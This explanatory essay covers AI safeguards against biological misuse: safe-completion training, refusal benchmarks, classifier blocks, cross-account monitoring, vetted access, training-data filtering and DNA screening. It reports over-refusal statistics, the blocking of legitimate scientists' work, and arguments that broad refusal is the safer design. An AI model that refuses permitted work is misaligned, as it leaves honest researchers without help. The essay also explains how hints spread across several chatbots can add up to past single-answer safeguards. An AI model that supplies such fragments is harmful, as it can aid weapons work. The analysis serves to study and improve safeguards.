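OpenAI's post *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses a question about fireworks to explain why the company moved away from the first policy. The user asks for the electrical details of igniting a firework from a distance, and could be preparing a display, working on a school project or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3 model treated the question as harmless and answered it in full, with figures and a parts list. The paper behind the post, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), reports that o3 refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information. The refusal protected very little, since o3 had already given that information in reply to the first version.

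GPT-5, which OpenAI trained differently, withheld the figures even when the question was worded innocently. It told the asker to follow the safety standards for displays, work under a licensed technician and get the ignition data from the manufacturer. It also offered to write a checklist of questions for suppliers and a set of equations, with the manufacturer's values left for the asker to fill in. A professional loses little from this kind of answer, called a safe completion, because she ought to use the manufacturer's figures anyway. The answer does tell a bomb-maker where to find the figures, but he could probably have guessed that.

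### How OpenAI trains a model to trim its answers

The training has two stages. In the first, Yuan and colleagues show a model a question with OpenAI's written safety policy on the subject, and record its reasoning and answer. Another model discards the unsafe answers. The researchers then train the new model on the rest without showing it the policy, so it learns to apply the rules from memory. The examples teach three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless question, high-level guidance on a restricted subject, and a polite refusal with alternatives when even partial help would be unsafe.

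In the second stage, the model answers more questions, and two scoring models rate each answer from 0 to 1. One rates safety, giving 0 to a severe violation of the policy and something in between to a mild one. The other rates helpfulness, and gives credit either for doing what the user asked or for offering good alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is the product of the two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

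Suppose, with invented scores, that a full answer to the fireworks question scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance that points to the proper manuals might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer with the highest reward, which here is the general guidance.

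Multiplying the scores also means that an answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety earns 0.72, more than the fully safe answer. Many fragments would probably score in this range, because each is at worst a mild violation. The scoring models also rate one answer at a time, so a model that gave six slightly unsafe answers would lose a little reward on each, but the formula doesn't account for their combined effect.

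OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to fit the new training. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse if a question came too close to asking for advice or instructions. Under the new one, an answer is unsafe if it amounts to "meaningful facilitation", that is, if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For instance, the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of commonly known methods. Intent still matters, but only as a reason to refuse. If a user says he wants to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

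### Safer, or only more helpful?

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two pairs of models. They built the first pair to differ only in whether the models had learned to refuse or to give safe completions. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5, which also differ in design, training data and general ability. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related questions from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers.

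GPT-5 gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 on dual-use questions and 10 points more often on openly malicious ones. In the matched pair, the model trained with the new method was also safer on dual-use questions. The two models were about equally safe on malicious questions overall, though the new method did slightly worse on requests about illegal acts. Its largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious questions. A bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness mark on these questions, so much of the gain came from more useful refusals.

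The researchers also used 620 questions related to biological risk, some of which looked dangerous but were harmless. The two matched models were equally safe on these questions, and the one with the new training was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 was clearly safer than o3 on the same questions, but the tie between the matched models suggests that much of that difference came from something other than safe completions.

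The evidence that the new method makes failures milder is stronger, because this happened in both comparisons. People also compared answers to 2,000 questions about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: people rated the answer safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair: people found it the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
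| o3 and GPT-5: people rated the answer safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: people found it the more helpful | 32% | 56% |
| o3 and GPT-5: moderate or high harm, as a share of unsafe biology answers | 42.7% | 14.7% |

The last row understates the improvement from o3 to GPT-5, since GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers. But OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models, and a model graded the severity of each failure. The human reviewers had a good record on office work, but the paper doesn't describe them as specialists in any dangerous subject, so they may not have recognised a fragment that could help someone cause harm.

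A milder failure is good news if the danger is an explicit recipe, but it is harder to interpret for leakage, because almost any grader will rate a short hint without figures as mild. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in longer conversations, a faster version of GPT-5 gave illicit advice significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI credits safe completions for this. However, the test looked for output that broke the policy, so it could miss a conversation in which every answer complied.

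### Why OpenAI's biology rule names troubleshooting

OpenAI set out its rule for biology in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), seven weeks before it released GPT-5. Under that rule, the general public should get "high-level insights that support expert understanding", without enough detail for a novice to misuse. OpenAI singles out detailed step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting of laboratory work as risky in the wrong hands.

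OpenAI's rule names both instructions, which are explicit recipes, and troubleshooting, which is largely debugging cues. Naming both matters because a rule against recipes alone would allow a model to tell someone why his last attempt failed. In the six-step chain, finding the failed step saved more work than six hints about how to do the steps better. On paper, then, the rule covers what may be the most valuable kind of fragment. OpenAI's general policy on illegal activity also lists troubleshooting.

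The rule fits its target less well. OpenAI wants to stop novices, but a debugging cue mainly helps someone whose process nearly works. The high-level insight that the rule allows is most useful to experts, who can fill in the details themselves. A malicious expert would therefore still get much of the help he needs, while an honest graduate student whose experiment has failed would get an overview she could have found in her textbook. OpenAI may think this acceptable if it worries more about novices, and in the same post it promises fuller help for vetted institutions.

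### Closing most of a subject

Anthropic's older safeguards also focused on novices and known weapons, as the five biology cases showed. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), tests had shown that models such as Claude Opus 4 were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give the same assurance about its newest models, so it has restricted their use for a wide range of dual-use biology.

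Anthropic went furthest with Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company acknowledges it knew this would block many legitimate questions. It did so because most users don't ask about biology, and building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. When the classifier flags a question, a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, answers it instead.

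In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, and in its tests the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. If the mix of questions stayed the same, about that share of the earlier switches was unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

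The switch to Opus 5 makes the block less disruptive for honest users, but also less protective. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, and Anthropic says it can't help a malicious user as much as the strongest model, Fable 5, could. But Opus 5 is still very capable, and it is the model that drafted the smallpox-family grant application.

WDBO reports that only one misuse case in Anthropic's September document, a campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable 5 or another of the company's most powerful models. The broad block may have helped. But the document covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was available for only the last part of that period, so there was less time for anyone to misuse it or for Anthropic to notice.

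### Where 52 models draw the line

Anyone who blocks everything and then narrows the block needs a way to tell when to stop narrowing. For *BioTIER*, a test from SecureBio, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions in three sets (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026).

| Set | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted safety testers |
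| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists whose institution oversees their work |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

For an ordinary user, a model should refuse the 398 questions in the first two sets and answer those in the third. The third set is harder than it sounds because 10 of its 24 topics are deliberately close to the boundary. These topics include harmless or widely known facts about risky subjects.

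The researchers put every question to 52 models ten times. Under-refusal was common, with models correctly refusing anywhere from 5.6% to 96.4% of the dangerous questions. Over-refusal was rarer, and most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly the most cautious models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of correct refusals but answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions. Its mistakes were concentrated near the boundary between harmless and dangerous questions, so it refused ordinary biology questions much less often than harmless questions overall.

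Even a modest rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because honest users far outnumber malicious ones. If 10 of 10,000 questions like those in the test were dangerous, a model with Sonnet 4.6's rates would refuse nearly all 10, along with about 2,370 harmless ones. A model that refused 73.5% of the dangerous questions and 2% of the harmless ones would refuse seven of the 10, along with about 200 harmless ones. The stricter model would stop two or three more dangerous answers but block over 2,000 more harmless questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one answer could do, which the test doesn't measure.

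The two kinds of error can change independently. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to the harmless ones hardly changed. Google had apparently changed the safeguards around the model after its release. Over the same period, the refusal rate on dangerous questions fell by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, so any ranking of models by these scores goes out of date quickly.

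BioTIER measures access to information more than leakage. Marshall and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains only generic or neighbouring information, and as an answer if it contains any of the requested information. GPT-5's reply about fireworks would presumably count as a refusal. One useful hint would count the same as a full procedure. BioTIER also tests one question at a time, so it doesn't measure what several answers add up to.

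In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) tried to measure partial answers. They gave 19 models the same biology research prompts and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nine of 18 models tended to hedge but help with dual-use prompts, which a simple count of refusals misses. Such a reply could be a good safe completion, or it could include a warning and still leak information that helps someone cause harm.

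Weidener and Brkić also found that models that refuse more often don't necessarily refuse the right prompts. They scored how well each model separated riskier prompts from safer ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts.

### Can a vague answer still point the way?

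The obvious objection to safe completions is that even general guidance can point a user in the right direction. Suppose a model tells the cook with streaky chocolate that the problem is how the chocolate cooled, and refers her to the manufacturer for temperatures. She now knows which step to fix, even though the model gave her no numbers.

OpenAI can rightly reply that a broad overview of commonly known facts gives little uplift, but the cook received a diagnosis, which was valuable because it closely fitted her batch. Removing numbers makes an answer less specific and removing steps makes it less complete, but neither makes it fit the user's situation less closely.

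If fragments are valuable because they fit the user's specific problem, a trimmed answer on a dangerous subject should leave out the diagnosis before the textbook facts. The model could list the usual causes of streaks without saying which one applies to this batch, so the cook would have to test them herself. OpenAI's ban on troubleshooting is a similar rule, but a grader who checks mainly for quantities and steps wouldn't enforce it.

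This doesn't help honest users who need the diagnosis. The trade-off theorem still applies fully to them, because when an honest user and a malicious one need the same sentence, no way of trimming the answer can give it to only the honest user.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

A refusal can confirm a guess, as it did with the cook's eighth explanation, and a more accurate filter makes this worse. Suppose a user has eight equally likely guesses, only the right one is dangerous, and he asks about one of them. At the strict model's refusal rates above, a refusal raises his confidence in that guess from 12.5% to about 37%. At the more precise model's rates, a refusal raises it to 84%, because that model rarely refuses a harmless question.

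Refusing every question on the subject avoids this. If the model refuses all eight guesses, he learns only that the topic is forbidden. Anthropic's update to Fable 5 therefore had a hidden drawback, since a user can now learn more from each remaining block about the question that triggered it. The update is probably still worthwhile, given how many harmless questions the old classifier blocked.

A safe completion can also avoid the signal by treating all eight guesses at the same level of generality and confirming none of them. GPT-5 did something similar with the fireworks. It named the details it was withholding, but the asker had already listed them, so he learned nothing from the list. A refusal that mentioned a danger the user hadn't thought of would be much worse.

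Developers can also charge for refusals, which makes it expensive to collect many of them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for biology questions that it blocks before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An honest user whose question sets off the classifier by mistake also pays, although Anthropic says such mistakes are least common in the categories where it charges. The classifier also reads files and search results, so a researcher can trigger a block with text she didn't write.

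### What do scientists lose?

Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A delay in such an emergency could hurt people. The article also reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to let their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

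Broad blocks also make models harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Outsiders therefore know less about the abilities Anthropic was worried enough to block.

Anthropic's defence is that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a blocked question is usually only frustrating. This is Warren's "disparity of risk" again, and it could justify almost any block. The defence also assumes that the block keeps the information from people who would misuse it. In BioTIER, the least cautious of the 52 models answered 95% of the questions that it should have refused. Its answers may have been worse than a stronger model's, which the test didn't check. Even so, a strict developer can't count every refusal as a harm prevented.

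The evidence that restrictions hinder legitimate scientists is also weak. The hantavirus case is a single second-hand report, and refusal rates on test questions don't show how much work anyone failed to finish. Marshall and colleagues list how much restrictions hinder these scientists among the questions they still want to answer. A developer could measure this much as it would measure uplift. It could assign a group of biologists the same safe project, give half of them the restricted model and the other half an unrestricted one, and compare how long each half takes.

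## What can safeguards do beyond the single answer?

A safe completion limits what one answer reveals, but only someone who sees all the answers can tell what they add up to. Often no one sees them all, because they may come from several accounts, different companies' chatbots, or a model the user downloaded and runs himself.

Suppose the person attempting six steps gets three of her hints from one company's chatbot and three from another's. Even with perfect records, each company would see only that its own hints had raised her chance of finishing from 1.6% to 6.4%, but with all six hints her actual chance is 26%.

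With a downloaded model, there may be no records. Chan and colleagues consider control over access the most consequential safeguard for biological models because the others depend on it. Once developers publish a model's internal parameters, they can't monitor users, withdraw access or screen the outputs. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Of the advanced tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Many tools of this kind work on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary-language requests, so they can't detect the user's intent or refuse.

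### Looking across conversations

A company can at least review its own answers together, if it keeps them, to look for a project that no single request would reveal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it isn't enough.

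There is some evidence that safeguards work better when they look beyond a single conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated traffic, monitoring across accounts caught distributed misuse about 30% earlier than judging each conversation alone. The study tested only cyberattacks, not biology.

Storing conversations reduces users' privacy. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all questions and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. The rule affected organisations whose contracts had said that Anthropic would store nothing. It changed nothing for ordinary subscribers, whose conversations the company already kept. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read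 them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The company deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

Many customers in regulated industries still found this difficult to accept, because strict rules govern who may see the legal advice, unpublished financial information and drug safety reports they hold. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company announced a compromise on 1 September. Customers will be able to store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will search the records for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities, and report what it finds to the customer, whose staff will investigate.

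Anthropic plans to introduce the system in stages from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention, a considerable concession from a company that had called retention necessary. The compromise also relies on customers to investigate themselves. This makes sense for a bank worried about a stolen password, since the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does, but it would be less reassuring if the organisation itself were misusing the models. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data*.

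Even an accurate monitor will mostly flag honest people. Suppose ten of a million users are planning harm, and a monitor catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags will be planning harm, and someone will have to read the private conversations of about 1,000 honest users to find the nine. Biologists could easily make up a large share of those honest users, because they also ask long series of related questions about the same organism in their ordinary research.

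None of this lets one company see another's conversations. Companies could pool their records so that someone could see all six hints, but a shared store of everyone's questions would be much more intrusive than any one company's records. A more modest alternative is for companies to warn each other about particular accounts, as Anthropic did after the biology cases it reported in September.

### Vetting the users

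Trusted access means giving fuller answers to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. It is the most direct response to the trade-off theorem, under which an honest user who needs the forbidden fact can learn hardly more than an attacker if the developer treats both the same. A developer that knows who is asking can give the vaccine researcher a fuller answer and keep the strict limit for everyone else.

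OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run programmes of this kind, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI has several for the life sciences. It admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model that OpenAI first offered to selected customers and has offered to eligible organisations worldwide since 11 September. Anthropic announced its own scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Members get Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser restrictions on biology.

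| Programme | What users get | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Special Access | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | Selected institutions with service agreements |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | A model built for life-science research | Eligible organisations worldwide |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's main models for biology work | Vetted organisations |
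| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research | At launch, US organisations only |

The third programme in the table has the most detailed published conditions, which OpenAI lists in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for their organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI also asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees the access. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, and cover certain costs if use that breaks the terms leads to a third-party claim.

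These conditions suit a pharmaceutical company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that such companies already have protocols for handling dangerous biological material and that "we can piggyback on those protocols". That saves AI companies from inventing their own vetting system, but it leaves out people who work outside such institutions. An independent researcher has no organisation to apply through. A start-up with four employees may struggle to name someone responsible for insider threats, and a graduate student's access depends on whether her university has applied.

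Access also depends on location. Anthropic enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and says it is working with the government to admit more organisations at home and abroad. Life scientists can apply to use the next version, according to Anthropic's later page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but the model is still limited to vetted organisations. The cheap subscriptions offered in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* gave biologists and chemists access only to the weaker Opus models. A laboratory in a country that the companies don't serve can't use any of this, even if it is tracking an outbreak.

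The vetting conditions show what OpenAI checks, but they aren't evidence that the checks keep out the wrong people. A reviewer can confirm that an institute exists and has a biosafety officer, but learning what each employee wants is much harder. Chan and colleagues single out insiders as a distinct risk because insiders can get past verification and monitoring. An honest applicant might also not know what her work is for, as was true of most of the researchers at Biopreparat.

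Trusted access makes harmful users rarer among those who get full answers. But a mistake in vetting is worse than an ordinary leak, because the people who pass are likely to be experts, who can do more with each fragment. This is a good reason to combine trusted access with monitoring, as Anthropic does by keeping Mythos conversations for 30 days by default.

### Leaving the material out of training

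Neither monitoring nor vetting works on a model that anyone can download. But a developer can remove hazardous documents from the model's training data, so that it never learns what they contain and every downloaded copy includes this safeguard.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 study that also found flaws in the WMDP questions. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and used an automatic filter to remove text related to biological threats from some of the models' training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

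They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after training. Those safeguards train a model to withhold or suppress information it still contains, whereas filtering leaves much less to recover.

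But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, because filtering limits what a model learns in training much more than how well it reasons about text it is given. Suppose a developer removed everything about chocolate from a model's training text. The model couldn't tell the cook what temperature to use, but if she gave it a page from a textbook, it could find the temperature there and compare it with hers.

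This seriously limits what filtering can do about leakage, because people who ask for help with a process supply much of the information themselves. Filtering still has some use, because they would first have to find the right page. In the *Progressive* case, Warren thought it took expertise to know which public facts were relevant, and a model that had never learned the subject would be little help in working out what to look for.

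Work on specialised biological models has been less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later recovered a modest ability to make predictions about one such virus, and conclude that filtering alone is insufficient. This is compatible with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who studied models that learn from text, because a DNA model may be able to generalise from related organisms that remain in its data. Restricting training data still has considerable support, and more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological training data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

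Filtering hurts honest users who work on the filtered subject. A filtered model's unchanged performance on unrelated subjects is little evidence of how well it would serve a virologist, whose questions are close to the removed text. Vetting her wouldn't help, because the model lacks the knowledge, so the developer would have to train another version for her. Filtering also doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded, or developers who choose not to filter.

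### Checking orders for DNA

Some projects require the user to buy something physical. A seller can check the order without knowing whether the buyer learned what to ask for from one chatbot, several chatbots or a library.

The clearest case is synthetic DNA. Many laboratories send a sequence to a company that makes the DNA for them, turning a design on a computer into a molecule that can work in a living cell. Before making the DNA, the company can check the order against a database of sequences of concern and, if it finds a match, ask questions or refuse the order. Chan and colleagues want companies to verify the customer as well and to keep secure records of what they make.

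If a physical check stopped nine in ten attempts at the six-step chain, the chance of finishing would fall from 26% to 2.6% for someone with all six hints, and from 1.6% to 0.16% for someone with none. If a developer instead withheld three of the hints, the chance for a user who couldn't find them elsewhere would fall from 26% to 6.4%, but it would return to 26% if another chatbot supplied them. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the check does nothing for a route that avoids the step it guards. Where the check applies, it is close to the keystone sought in the literature on classification, a single step that protects the whole chain.

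In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues report that screening practices differ substantially between companies and have weaknesses. They also report that after researchers privately disclosed one weakness, revised screening methods detected substantially more of the sequences that earlier versions had missed. Screening tools can improve, but people have to keep testing them.

Screening delays honest customers' orders, adds paperwork and makes the orders less confidential, which matters because a competitor could learn from an order what a company is developing. The database is also sensitive because it is in effect a list of the sequences that worry specialists most. A system called SecureDNA compares orders with the database without revealing either one.

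The law has developed more slowly than the technology. The main American rules, from 2024, require researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace those rules. Neither document required every company to screen every order. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place binding duties on sellers, but it needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues were still calling for standard definitions of a sequence of concern, which suggests that companies had no common standard.

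DNA screening also does not cover chemical weapons, so it would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks. For a group like that, the equivalent safeguard would be controls on chemicals and equipment.

### Restrict the knowledge or guard the materials?

Few people in this debate want only one kind of safeguard. OpenAI restricted its models' answers about biology in 2025, and the document describing those restrictions also called for better DNA screening, earlier detection of new pathogens and protection of infrastructure against biological threats. People disagree about which safeguards should come first when money, political attention and the patience of honest scientists are limited.

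One argument for restricting knowledge is that it can be done quickly. Anthropic rewrote and retrained its biology classifier within weeks, while a government may need years to pass a law on DNA orders or build a network to detect outbreaks. Anthropic also says its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If that is right, access to the strongest models currently limits what such an actor can do, and the company that provides the models can restrict their answers without waiting for anyone. But the claim rests on the company's own assessment, and outsiders have had trouble testing the model.

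Anthropic has also argued that getting hold of materials is becoming less of a bottleneck. This would make knowledge a larger share of what still holds people back, which would strengthen the case for restricting it. But one could equally conclude that governments should make materials harder to get again.

Those who would start with materials and defences can point out that their measures are useful however dangerous AI is, and nobody can measure that danger well. Steph Guerra of RAND told The Irish Times that "you can't test biology end to end", since no one can let a volunteer build a weapon, and David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk. A developer who overestimates the risk will refuse honest biologists needlessly, whereas better outbreak detection will still help a country deal with natural epidemics and laboratory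 accidents.

Defenders can also use the models that developers are restricting. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI says that advanced AI should give a meaningful advantage to the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, and proposes giving vetted partners access for that purpose. Broad refusals work against this if they also stop defenders. But defences take time to build and may fail when needed, and even an epidemic that is detected early is worse than no epidemic.

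The value of refusing an answer depends largely on how long a freely downloadable model takes to match the restricted ones. If it takes two years, refusing today delays the user by at most two years, unless he gives up in the meantime. That delay could be very valuable, just as Warren thought the time his ruling might save could be. But its value depends mainly on governments using it to tighten screening and prepare for outbreaks, because those protections will still work after the better model is free to download. This favours putting most new effort into controls on materials and defences against outbreaks, while developers keep narrow restrictions on the strongest models until those protections are in place.
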